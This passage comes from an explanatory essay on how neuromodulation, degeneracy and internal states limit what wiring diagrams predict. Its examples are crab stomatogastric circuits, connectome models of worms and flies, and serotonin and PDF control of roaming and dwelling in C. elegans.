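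Weimann and Marder tested for this in 1994 in *Cancer borealis*. They disturbed two neurons, VD and LG, that can fire with either rhythm. Disturbing a neuron that helps to generate a rhythm should shift the later cycles, whereas the rhythm should continue on schedule if the neuron merely follows it. When there was no gastric mill rhythm, disturbing either neuron could reset the pyloric rhythm. When the gastric mill rhythm was strong and the neurons had joined it, disturbing them could reset that rhythm instead. The same cells, with the same connections, therefore helped to generate two different rhythms.

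In *Neuropeptide fusion of two motor-pattern generator circuits* (1990), Dickinson, Mecsas and Marder reported that a neuropeptide can also fuse two rhythm-generating circuits. In *Construction of a pattern-generating circuit with neurons of different networks* (1991), Meyrand, Simmers and Moulins described a more elaborate reorganisation in lobsters, in which a modulatory input builds a swallowing-like rhythm from neurons that belong to other circuits.

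The input comes from a pair of neurons called PS, which connect to three networks that normally run independently: the gastric mill, the pyloric and one that drives the oesophagus. *Dynamic Construction of a Neural-Network from Multiple Pattern Generators* (Meyrand et al., 1994) reports what happened when a PS neuron was stimulated directly to make it fire rhythmically. Its firing overrode all three networks' rhythms and drew selected neurons from each network into a new rhythm. PS also excites the motor neurons that open a valve between the oesophagus and the stomach. Sensory receptors in that valve can set PS bursting, so the new rhythm comes at the right time for swallowing. Meyrand and colleagues argue that this is neither a simple merger of the three circuits nor a case of neurons switching from one existing circuit to another.

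This shows that a list of the ganglion's circuits and their members can be wrong within seconds of PS becoming active. It is less clear that the recruited neurons change their roles in the stricter sense. PS generates its own rhythm and imposes it on them through synapses, which a large enough wiring diagram would include, so one could describe these neurons as following a new and very powerful input. The circuit has a new mechanism for a new behaviour, though for each cell only the input may have changed.

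Fahoum and Blitz, in *Switching Neuron Contributions to Second Network Activity*, say that when a neuron switches networks through a known cellular mechanism, a modulator has usually strengthened or weakened the synapses between the networks, and the neuron passively follows the input it now receives. They wondered whether a neuron would be more active in its new network if the modulator changed the neuron itself.

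The crab neuron LPG, which has two copies, normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm. When a modulatory neuron called MCN5 is active, LPG fires with both the pyloric and gastric mill rhythms, adding long, slow bursts to its fast ones. Fahoum and Blitz studied this switch in *Neuronal Switching between Single- and Dual-Network Activity*, using one of MCN5's transmitters, a neuropeptide called Gly1-SIFamide. They silenced the pyloric pacemaker by injecting current into the PD neurons and blocked inhibition from the gastric mill neurons with a drug. The fast bursts depended on rhythmic input from the pacemaker through gap junctions. The slow bursts continued without rhythmic input from either network, so the peptide had enabled LPG to generate the slow rhythm itself.

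In later experiments, the researchers tested how this slow bursting affects the gastric mill network. They killed both LPG neurons with a light-activated dye and compared the rhythm before and after. The other neurons still produced a coordinated gastric mill rhythm, but fired at different rates. With LPG intact and the inhibitory synapses among those other neurons blocked, LPG alone was enough to coordinate them, although in a different pattern. LPG is therefore not essential to the gastric mill rhythm, but it joins this second network and shapes its activity, which counts as a modest change of role. The experiment also illustrates a limit of ablation, because if the researchers had checked only whether the rhythm survived, they would have concluded that LPG did nothing.

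*Central Pattern Generating Neurons Simultaneously Express Fast and Slow Rhythmic Activities* describes many neurons that, like LPG, belong to two rhythms at the same time. Some gastric mill neurons fire in pulses at the pyloric speed during their active phase, and the bursts of some pyloric neurons vary over each cycle of chewing. Membership in a circuit is partly a matter of degree, so a diagram that assigns each cell to one network is a simplification even when no modulator changes.

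### Why the same modulator can have different effects

A modulator's effect on a circuit depends on the state the circuit is already in, so a state-dependent explanation can't simply list each modulator with its effect.

Part of the reason is that neurons respond nonlinearly. In the equation above, a modulator that adds 0.3 to the gain leaves the resting activity of a unit at g = 0.5 unchanged at 0. For a unit at g = 0.8, the same increase takes the gain past 1, and the unit can then hold its activity at about +0.5 or −0.5. For a unit at g = 2, it only moves the two resting points from about ±0.96 to ±0.98. In *Neuromodulation and Individuality*, Maloney (2021) makes the general point that a modulator with a simple effect on one property of a circuit can have inconsistent effects on behaviour, depending on that property's starting value.

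Fickling and colleagues showed this kind of dependence with crab blood. They took ganglia from crabs that had not eaten for at least 24 hours and applied a low concentration of Gly1-SIFamide. In salt water, this dose started the gastric mill rhythm only occasionally. It started the rhythm more often in blood from an unfed crab, and more often still in blood from a crab that had eaten an hour earlier. All the ganglia came from unfed crabs, so the difference must have come from what the blood contained.

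The peptide had about the same effect in blood from unfed crabs as a tenfold higher dose had in salt water. Chemical analysis found no peptides of that family in blood from either fed or unfed crabs, so the blood probably did not add to the dose. Fickling and colleagues suggest that one or more other hormones make the circuit more responsive. The response also depended on the circuit's recent history, because after one application in blood, or at the higher dose, later applications started the rhythm less often.

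Over longer periods a circuit can adapt to losing its modulators. Blocking the input nerve usually stops the pyloric rhythm, but *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal of neuromodulators* reports that the rhythm eventually returns without them. Whether modulators appear necessary for the rhythm therefore depends on how long after the block a researcher records. In the notation r = g(W, s), the state s has to include both the chemicals present and the current condition of the neurons, which depends partly on their history.

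### Different circuits with the same rhythm

So far the wiring has stayed the same while the output changed. Conversely, different parameters or parts can produce the same output, which is called degeneracy.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified pyloric circuit to find out how much differences between individual animals matter. Experimenters usually average over animals, which treats these differences as noise, yet measurements of a single ion current in the same identified neuron differ severalfold from one animal to another. The simulated circuit had three cells, one for the AB and PD pacemaker, one for LP and one for PY, with seven synapses between them.

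They prepared five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different mixtures of ion channels, which makes 150 combinations of cells. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, from no connection at all to one strong enough almost to fix the receiving cell's voltage. Trying everything gave

150 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits.

Of these, 4,047,375 (20%) produced a pyloric-like rhythm, with the three cells bursting in the right order and a gap after the pacemaker's burst. As a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters, in which they had measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the delays between bursts. All 15 features fell within the range found in the animals in 452,516 of the simulated circuits (2.2% of the total).

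The surviving circuits varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the maximum strength. Even among circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every feature, most synapses varied over the full range. Conversely, circuits with identical synapses but different cells could produce completely different patterns, including some in which one or more cells never burst.

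A researcher therefore can't infer the strengths of the synapses from a normal pyloric rhythm. The rhythm rules out nearly 98% of the candidate circuits, but more than 450,000 remain. A model that reproduces the rhythm perfectly shows one possible mechanism, but it is weak evidence that a particular lobster works that way. Similarly, separately trained language models may give the same answers through different mechanisms.

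Some conclusions about mechanism still hold. Only 0.1% of the circuits that met the strict standard had an LP-to-PY synapse stronger than 3 nanosiemens, a low value on the scale tested, and this synapse is also weak in real animals. The speed of the rhythm depended largely on which pacemaker cell a circuit had. *Optimization and variability can coexist* finds a similar pattern in a crab model with 20 parameters, where the rhythm is very sensitive to some combinations of parameters and barely affected by others. An inference from output to mechanism can succeed if it concerns one of the sensitive combinations.

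The model left out two types of neuron and simplified the rest, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about lobsters. They also depend on which values the researchers chose to try. Prinz and colleagues add that real circuits must work under many modulators, and that requiring the same of the models might rule out more of them. Changing the conditions is a good way to tell degenerate circuits apart. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* explains that model neurons with different conductances may fire alike in one set of external conditions but respond in qualitatively different ways when those conditions change. Some modellers now try to recover a range of possible models instead of choosing one, as in *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025).

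### How modulation can work in animals that differ

Degeneracy creates a problem for the animal, because if no two crabs have quite the same conductances, a modulator that makes one crab chew might do something else in another. The same problem appears in the equation for the self-exciting unit. The unit's behaviour depends only on the product g·w, so a unit with g = 2 and w = 1 acts exactly like one with g = 0.5 and w = 4. If a modulator lowers the gain g of both by 0.4, the first unit's product falls to 1.6 and it can still hold a memory, but the second unit's product falls to 0.4 and it no longer can.

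The danger is greatest for the properties that modulators often change. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 models of the pyloric circuit that had similar rhythms but widely different conductances. They then made random changes of increasing size, either to the 27 conductances of the cells' own channels or to the seven synaptic ones, and counted how often the rhythm persisted. Some models were more robust than others, but all were more sensitive to changes in the cells' own conductances than in the synaptic ones. A connectome omits the cells' own conductances, on which the rhythm depended most.

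Real modulators nevertheless have fairly consistent effects, and they may sometimes make individual differences matter less. Maloney describes an experiment in which researchers used a computer to create artificial synapses between living neurons and varied their strength. Adding serotonin, or a drug called oxotremorine, widened the range of strengths at which the cells produced a rhythm, so more circuits could produce one.

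Fyon and Drion propose that feedback also helps. They simulated 200 neurons with different conductances but similar tonic firing, and tried to make them all burst. In one version, which they call sharp modulation, the modulator changed two conductances regardless of what the cell was doing. This worked at first. But neurons slowly regulate themselves, adjusting all their channels to keep their internal calcium near a target. Once this process had acted on the simulated cells, the results became unreliable, and some neurons stopped bursting.

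In the other version, the modulator's effect depended on each cell's activity and current conductances. The controller first calculated how far the two conductances had to move in that particular neuron to produce bursting, then kept correcting them. All the neurons burst and kept bursting while their calcium returned to its target. In the self-exciting unit, this modulator would lower the gain g by whatever amount brings g·w to a particular value, rather than by a fixed amount. The reduction would differ between units, but they would all behave the same way.

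The simulations also make washout a less reliable way to rule out plasticity. When Fyon and Drion removed the modulator after sharp modulation, the neurons returned to tonic firing, but at slightly different rates because their channels had adjusted. Repeated exposure could add up to a lasting change even though the wiring stayed the same.

Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to a whole network in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*. Their model has four motor neurons, one for each leg, and two groups of neurons that inhibit them, one in a pattern suited to trotting and the other in a pattern suited to galloping. To select a gait, the controller keeps one group bursting and switches the other to tonic firing. In all 200 versions they tried, this moved the network from gallop to trot without changing any connection,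 although conductances varied up to fivefold between versions. This mechanism is close to gating, since each group has its own gait and the modulator determines which group dominates.

Both studies are simulations, and the controller doesn't represent a particular chemical pathway. Fyon and Drion cite experimental evidence that real modulation depends on a cell's activity, but it is still unknown whether crabs solve the problem this way. In the gait model, modulation selected the rhythm, but only from those that the fixed wiring allowed. With one neuron for each gait, Fyon and colleagues proved from the network's symmetries that the gallop they wanted could not exist, and their simulations of that version produced no stable gait. The gallop was possible with two neurons for each gait, inhibiting one another in turn.

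## How much a wiring diagram predicts in worms and flies

The stomatogastric ganglion is small and unusually well studied, so it could be a special case. The worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila* allow a broader test because researchers have mapped nearly all the synapses of both animals and can compare predictions from the maps with what the neurons do.

A prediction made from a connectome can fail because the modeller guessed the strength or sign of the synapses wrongly, because signals travel by routes that the map leaves out, or because neurons affect one another differently when the animal is in a different state. Only the last reason counts directly against a static explanation, since a modeller could correct the other two errors once and still give each neuron one permanent role.

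### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured functional connectivity across the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and fluoresce more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds a laser activated a single neuron for up to half a second, while a microscope recorded the others. The worms were awake but could barely move.

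The results from 113 worms cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them (6%), the second neuron responded reliably enough to count as functionally connected to the first. The other 94% may still include connected pairs, because Randi and colleagues used a separate statistical test to show that a pair is not connected, and many pairs passed neither test. The 6% includes indirect effects, since a signal may pass through several other neurons between the two.

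The wiring did predict some of this. Two neurons were more likely to be functionally connected if a synapse joined them, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between them grew. Yet a large fraction of the directly wired pairs passed the test for having no functional connection. To find out what the whole network ought to do, the researchers simulated it, basing the strength of each connection on its number of synapses and the sign on gene expression. They then compared the predicted response sizes with the measured ones. The usual measure of fit is

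R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the mean).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average response for every pair scores 0. The anatomical model scored below 0.

Synapse counts are a crude guide to connection strength, so Randi and colleagues also chose the strengths and signs that best matched their measurements, still using only connections in the map. The fit improved but remained poor.

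### Signals outside the synapses

Experiments with mutant worms helped to show what the wiring diagram omits. Neurons store neuropeptides and monoamines in dense-core vesicles, small sacs that release their contents when they fuse with the cell's outer membrane. Worms without a working *unc-31* gene lack a protein involved in this fusion, but most of their signalling through synapses should continue, so a response that occurs in normal worms but not in the mutants probably depends on chemicals from these vesicles.

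In 18 mutant worms, a smaller share of neuron pairs were functionally connected than in normal worms. The anatomical model also fitted the mutants better, though still poorly. Fifty-three pairs were functionally connected in normal worms and passed the test for no connection in the mutants. The neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses, is a good example of this kind of signalling. Stimulating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the anatomical model predicted would not respond, and these responses were weak or absent in the mutants. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appeared in only one of four mapped worms.

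Some of these signals took less than a second. In those cases the peptides acted much like ordinary neurotransmitters, directly exciting other cells instead of adjusting how they respond. This limits what the atlas can contribute to the argument about roles, because adding the missing route to the diagram could be enough to account for a fast peptide signal from RID.

In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) drafted a map of the peptide routes. They matched the neurons that make each peptide with those that have its receptor, much as Bentley and colleagues had, and drew on laboratory tests of more than 55,000 possible peptide-receptor combinations. They assumed that peptides can travel beyond the cells in contact with the sender, because otherwise 21 of the 23 receptors they examined would sit on at least one neuron that could never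 receive the matching peptide.

The resulting peptide network contains 34% of all possible links if peptides travel only within a bundle of nerve fibres, and 44% if they can cross a region such as the head, compared with 2.5% for the network of synapses. Only about 5% of the pairs linked by peptides also share a chemical synapse. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, so they look isolated on a standard wiring diagram, but peptides connect them to much of the nervous system.

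If each neuron could signal to a third of the others, the map would be compatible with almost any pattern of activity. Like the earlier draft, it shows only which signals are possible.

*Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling* (Sunil, Benali and Moutuou, 2026) suggests that most of the peptide network doesn't simply duplicate the synaptic wiring. The study calculated how easily signals should spread through the synapses, giving longer paths exponentially less weight, and compared the result with randomly rewired networks. About 10% of the peptide links ran alongside synaptic pathways that were stronger than in the rewired networks. Another 78% ran alongside pathways that weren't, and the rest had no synaptic counterpart. These percentages come from a theoretical model of how signals spread, with no recordings of activity.

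Biologists also use connectomes more loosely, sorting neurons into modules and picking out highly connected hubs for clues to what the neurons do. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) did this for 188 head neurons, first with the synapses and then with the functional connections from the atlas. They found 20 modules in the synaptic network and six in the functional one. Only one module was much the same in both, and it consisted almost entirely of neurons in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which has few synapses with the rest of the nervous system. The two networks shared only two hubs, a left-right pair of neurons that helps to drive backward crawling.

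Part of this mismatch may come from the measurements. Neurons tested more often in the atlas tended to have more functional connections (a correlation of 0.71), though Dvali and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain which neurons were hubs. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites experiments in which anatomical hubs were strongly associated with correlations in activity across the brain, and in which inhibiting several of them disrupted those correlations. But a neuron's position in the wiring diagram poorly predicts how many other neurons will respond when that neuron alone is stimulated.

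### A model restricted to real synapses

The strongest evidence for the wiring comes from the same laboratory. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, fitted a model to the atlas's recordings but allowed it only the connections that exist in the connectome. In outline, a model of this type works as follows:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + u(t) + noise

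Here x(t) lists every neuron's activity at time t, u(t) is the stimulation, and A is a table of connection strengths. The strength between two neurons can be nonzero only if the connectome contains a synapse between them. The fitting procedure sets the size and sign of each strength that can be nonzero.

Stimulating a neuron can still affect neurons it has no direct connection to. Suppose one neuron drives a second with a strength of 0.5, and the second drives a third with a strength of 0.4. Activity of 1 in the first then produces 0.5 in the second after one step and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in the third after two.

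Creamer and colleagues tested the model on worms they had not used to fit it. Its predictions correlated with these worms' responses 92% as strongly as the responses of one group of worms correlated with those of another. This comparison is needed because worms differ from one another, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. If the correlation between groups were 0.5, for instance, the model's would be 0.46. Models with a shuffled connectome and the same number of connections did much worse. Allowing connections outside the connectome didn't improve the predictions.

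The results conflict less than they seem to. The positions of the synapses rule out many models but don't determine the synapses' strengths and signs. Creamer and colleagues inferred those from recordings of activity, and could not have made the same predictions from electron microscope images alone.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Randi and colleagues had also tried fitting the strengths and signs, although their fit relied on simplifying assumptions. The figures of "below 0" and "92%" are also on different scales. For Randi and colleagues, a score of 1 meant a perfect match. Creamer and colleagues compared their model with what was reproducible between animals. If responses reproduce poorly, a model can come close to that limit and still miss most of the variation.

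A good prediction from a model with only synapses also doesn't prove that every signal travels through them. RID has weak, indirect synaptic routes to the neurons it affects through peptides. In principle, a fitting procedure could strengthen those routes until they reproduced the peptides' effect. The model would then make correct predictions about normal worms for the wrong reason, and its predictions about *unc-31* mutants would fail. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, says most signalling happens "along the wires". Creamer adds that signalling outside synapses may still be very important for individual connections.

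Neither result shows how much the connections change with the worm's state. The atlas combines trials from different worms and moments, and the responses varied in size, timing and even sign. Suppose stimulating one neuron raises another's activity by 1 in hungry worms and lowers it by 1 in fed worms. If half the worms are hungry, the average is 0, and the first neuron seems to have no effect on the second. A model with a single table of connection strengths can't represent this reversal. Missing it wouldn't lower the model's score much, because the score is judged against how reproducible the responses are, so such differences between worms count as a limit on prediction and not as a failure of the model.

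So the 92% figure is compatible with either a lot of state dependence or very little. Some of the variation may come from differences between individual worms in wiring and gene expression. The variation is unlikely to be all noise, since *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports neurons that change what they encode with behavioural state. The worms in the atlas may also have been in an unusual state, because they were immobilised, and worms of this strain crawled at less than a quarter of the normal speed even when free to move. Leifer would like to put worms into a particular state, such as hunger, and see how the signalling changes.

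### Simulating a fly's brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the 127,400 neurons in a connectome of the adult fly's central brain. Each model neuron has a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, fires if its inputs raise it to −45, and otherwise drifts back to rest. The strength of a connection is proportional to its number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on which neurotransmitter the sending cell probably uses. The model has one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving cell's voltage, which is the same throughout the brain.

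When the researchers activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, the signal reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 with shuffled strengths.

The model predicted that 11 of 106 types of neuron would activate MN9 when stimulated. When Shiu and colleagues used light to stimulate each type in living flies, 10 of those 11 made the proboscis extend, as did 4 of the 95 that the model predicted would not activate MN9. Across all 164 predictions they could test, 91% were correct. That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because most neurons have no effect on the proboscis. Answering "no effect" for all 106 types would have been right 87% of the time. Without those 106 tests, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is probably the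 fairer number.

Some of the successes were harder to guess. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae both connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate the neuron strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancelled the other group's effect, so the prediction depended on wiring beyond the two direct connections.

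What the model leaves out may explain two of its wrong predictions. In real flies, activating a type of neuron called Phantom extends the proboscis, but in the model it has no effect. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which releases the cells that drive MN9. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so there is no inhibition to remove. The model also wrongly predicted that feeding would not require a type called Usnea. Disrupting a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea had the same effect as silencing the neurons, so Usnea may act through peptides, which the model does not include.

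The model also omits gap junctions and internal states such as hunger, which partly determines whether a real fly extends its proboscis to sugar. Its accuracy is good evidence that wiring and transmitter types can explain how a taste leads to a movement under one set of conditions, but that explanation wasn't tested under others.

Fitting a model to a task falls between fitting almost nothing and fitting recordings of activity. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network from the measured connections among 64 types of neuron that process visual motion. They chose the neurons' unknown properties so that the network performed the visual computation, without using recordings of neural activity. The network then predicted activity in the real visual system. This approach requires knowing the circuit's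 function, which is easier for motion detection than for a circuit whose function may change with internal state.

### Realistic movement from the wrong wiring

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected the brain model of Shiu and colleagues to a simulated fly body. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on it, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how this works. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Every 15 milliseconds, software reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then compute the leg movements.

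Eon Systems is fairly frank about the limitations. It chose the conversion from neural activity to commands partly by hand, and it calls the visual system's activity "decorative" because that activity has little influence on what the fly does. Internal state, learning and hormones are largely missing. The company also warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can reproduce an animal's full range of behaviour. The video is particularly weak evidence about wiring because the trained controllers can already produce walking and grooming. A short list of rules for when to do each might produce a similar video without any connectome.

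Another 2026 model, the digital sphinx, was deliberately built with the wrong connectome. Its makers attached the worm's 302-neuron network to a simulated fly body, connecting the fly's sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints. The simulated fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs. Because the artificial network had learned to produce the movements, almost any network with sufficiently varied activity could have replaced the worm's.

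*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's connectome as the architecture of a trained controller, so the wiring and the body at least come from the same species. But moving the body successfully wouldn't show that the exact connections matter. According to Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, the apparent advantages of real connectomes in trained networks have largely disappeared when compared with rewired networks whose neurons keep the same number of connections.

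Guan and colleagues made this kind of comparison without training any connections. They simulated the leg circuits in two connectomes of the fly's nerve cord, which does a similar job to a spinal cord. For each connectome, they built 30 rewired versions that preserved different amounts of its structure. They gave every network input through the same two neurons that start forward walking, and used the same search to adjust only three overall settings in each.

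Rhythm was easy to produce. In one connectome, 9 of the 30 rewired networks were at least as rhythmic as the real one, and 14 were in the other. The real wiring was better at making opposing muscles take turns, as they must for a leg to swing forward and back. On a score that is positive when opposing muscle groups alternate and negative when they act together, the two real networks reached 0.31 and 0.17, while the best rewired versions reached 0.14 and 0.08.

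The researchers traced this difference to how neurons divide their influence between opposing muscles. In the real networks, neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit the opposing group through an intermediate cell. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing groups, the rhythm continued but the muscles no longer alternated. Swapping inputs within a group had much less effect. In the second connectome, some results missed the criteria the researchers had set in advance, but the effects went in the same direction as in the first. A walking rhythm in a connectome model is therefore weak evidence that the map matters, much weaker than coordination between opposing muscles.

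In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied similar controls to a whole nervous system. They simulated 172,433 neurons from one fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the parameter values that Shiu and colleagues had used, and connected the network to a simulated body by two fixed rules. In arenas with walls, the simulated flies reached 95% of odour sources. With rewired connections they reached 18%, and a random walk reached about 7%. When the researchers replayed the original leg commands without sensory input, the flies reached 2%. The rules linking brain and body are artificial, but they were the same for the real and rewired networks, so they can't account for the difference in performance.

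The map was less successful when Minnick and colleagues tested individual pathways outside the body. Of 15 pathways with known effects on behaviour, seven passed criteria the researchers wrote down beforehand. One that failed was the final step of the escape response, which relies on gap junctions in real flies. It worked once the researchers added an equivalent connection by hand. The network also responded far too strongly to smells. An odour activated about 68% of the cells in one memory centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. Weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength brought the response close to the normal range.

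The result most relevant to internal states concerns DNa02, a neuron on each side of the brain that makes a walking fly turn. In an otherwise silent network, activating DNa02 on one side increased the drive to the legs on that side. After Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron a low level of random background input, the same activation reduced the drive. The reduction narrowly missed the threshold they had set in advance, but it occurred in every run and matches real flies, in which DNa02 shortens the steps on its own side.

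The reversal probably has the same cause as the model's failure with Phantom, since inhibition can only reduce activity that is already there. No synapse changed its strength or sign, so a fixed description of each connection could still be accurate. But whether "DNa02 increases the drive to the legs on its own side" was true depended on how active the rest of the network was.

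## Internal states in worms

To find out how much neurons' effects depend on internal state, as Leifer hopes to do, researchers first need to know when a worm is in such a state. A worm that crawls faster while someone prods it may only be responding to the prod. A change in behaviour counts as an internal state if it outlasts its trigger, affects several behaviours together and alters how the animal responds to new stimuli.

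Persistence is easiest to test with a brief stimulus. *Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* points out that many standard worm experiments use stimuli that last as long as the behaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether the nervous system or the stimulus is sustaining it. Atanas and colleagues used a laser to warm the surface around a worm's head by 10°C for one second, and the temperature returned to normal within three seconds. The worm backed away at once, then ate less and reversed more often for minutes. Its behaviour was normal again within an hour.

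Cermak, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Whole-organism behavioral profiling reveals a role for dopamine*, measured how worms' behaviours change together. They filmed 30 worms for six hours each and used software to score posture, crawling, feeding, egg-laying and defecation. A statistical model of the worms' postures fitted best with nine states. One was roaming, in which worms travel fast and lay the most eggs, and the other eight were variants of a slower state called dwelling. Feeding rates were the same in all nine, so a state needn't affect everything an animal does. The dwelling variants lasted only about ten seconds each, and whether to count them as separate states is partly a matter of convenience.

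*Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* describes brain states as the basis for animals' different responses to the same stimulus. These differences in response matter most for the argument against static explanations.

### How serotonin and PDF keep two states apart

A worm on a lawn of bacteria switches abruptly between roaming and dwelling even when nothing around it changes. While dwelling, it moves slowly, turns often and stays in a small area. Worms roam more when food is scarce or poor. Flavell, Pokala and colleagues (2013), in *Serotonin and the Neuropeptide PDF Initiate and Extend Opposing Behavioral States*, found that the probability of a bout of dwelling lasting longer than t seconds is about

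P(duration > t) = e^(−t/482).

About 29% of bouts should therefore last more than ten minutes. Durations follow this pattern when the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the animal has been in it. Roaming bouts were a mix of two groups. About 85% belonged to a group that averaged 75 seconds, and the rest averaged nearly nine minutes.

To find out what controls these durations, Flavell and colleagues tested 57 mutants, most of which lacked a single receptor. Worms without the serotonin receptor MOD-1 had shorter bouts of dwelling and longer bouts of roaming, as did worms that couldn't make serotonin. Worms without the receptor for PDF (pigment-dispersing factor, a neuropeptide) showed the opposite pattern.

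A mutant lacks the receptor throughout its life, so the researchers also used light to change the signals suddenly. After one minute of stimulation of the serotonin-releasing neurons, 70% of roaming worms began to dwell, compared with 19% of controls. The stimulated worms kept dwelling after the stimulation ended. To imitate PDF, the researchers raised cyclic AMP in the cells that have its receptor, which made 77% of dwelling worms roam, compared with 11% of controls.

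Worms that lacked both receptors still roamed and dwelt, but only in short bouts. So serotonin and PDF trigger and prolong the two states, but the nervous system can produce short bouts of each without these signals.

The neurons that release and detect the two modulators have synapses with one another, but those synapses don't match the modulatory links found in the experiments. AVB, one of the PDF-releasing neurons, also drives forward crawling through ordinary synapses. It coordinates movement from moment to moment and influences, over minutes, how long the worm keeps roaming, so a single label for AVB would be incomplete even if the worm never changed state.

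Labels for modulators, such as "serotonin makes worms dwell", have similar problems. This label is true of serotonin from the neurons NSM and HSN, but Flavell and colleagues found no effect on exploration when they removed serotonin from another neuron, ADF. A 2026 review, *Deciphering the regulatory mechanism of neural behavioral decisions through biogenic amine-mediated modulation*, instead describes ADF's serotonin as promoting roaming through a different receptor, which conflicts with that finding but doesn't fit the label either.

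In *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*, Ji, Madan and colleagues (2021) investigated how the states last so long. They recorded ten types of neuron in moving worms and found that NSM became active about 23 seconds before dwelling began, then typically stayed active for minutes. In worms that lacked serotonin or MOD-1, NSM's bouts of activity were much shorter. Serotonin from NSM inhibits neurons with the MOD-1 receptor, and NSM's activity fell when they stimulated those neurons, so the inhibition is mutual.

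When NSM and its targets inhibit each other, NSM in effect excites itself. If a rise of 1 in NSM changes its targets' activity by −a, and a rise of 1 in the targets changes NSM's activity by −b, the effect on NSM is (−a) × (−b) = +ab. If this gain is large enough, NSM can stay active after the input ends, much as the self-exciting unit did in the model of modulation.

PDF helps keep the roaming and dwelling states separate. The neurons NSM and AVB were rarely highly active together in normal worms, but they often were in worms without the PDF receptor. Those worms frequently crawled at speeds between roaming and dwelling.

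### A neuron that can promote either state

A worm's surroundings also influence which state it enters. Ji and colleagues put worms on a thin patch of food near a denser one, so that the smell of food grew stronger in one direction. The worms roamed more than on uniform food and tended to start dwelling when they veered away from the dense patch.

This depended on AIA, a neuron that gets about 80% of its synaptic input from neurons that detect chemicals. Silencing AIA made worms roam less when there was an odour gradient and dwell less on uniform food, so AIA promotes roaming in the first setting and dwelling in the second.

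Ji and colleagues suggest that AIA always passes information about food odours to both the serotonin and the PDF systems, and that other inputs determine which system dominates. This would explain AIA's apparent change of role more simply than a real change would. Eating bacteria activates NSM directly, so more odour would favour dwelling if the worm is also eating more, and roaming if it isn't.

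The researchers tested AIA's two outputs by stimulating it with light. Weak stimulation mainly made roaming worms dwell, and stronger stimulation mainly made dwelling worms roam. Worms without serotonin lost the rapid switch to dwelling, and worms without the PDF receptor lost the switch to roaming. This is good evidence that AIA can act through both systems, but weaker evidence that it sends them the same signals in every context, because they didn't measure each output separately as the smells changed.

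If the explanation is right, AIA does not always promote roaming, but it may always pass on information about food odours. As with the fly neuron DNa02, AIA's effect on behaviour can reverse without any change in what the neuron itself does.

### Recording most of the head in moving worms

A study of ten types of neuron can't show how common such changes are. Atanas and colleagues recorded about 143 head neurons at a time in 14 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes each. They then asked how each neuron's activity related to the worm's velocity, the bending of its head and its feeding rate. Their model, slightly rearranged, is

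n(t) = b + [R(t)·(c₁v(t) + c₂h(t) + c₃p(t)) + s·(n(t−1) − b)] ÷ (s + 1).

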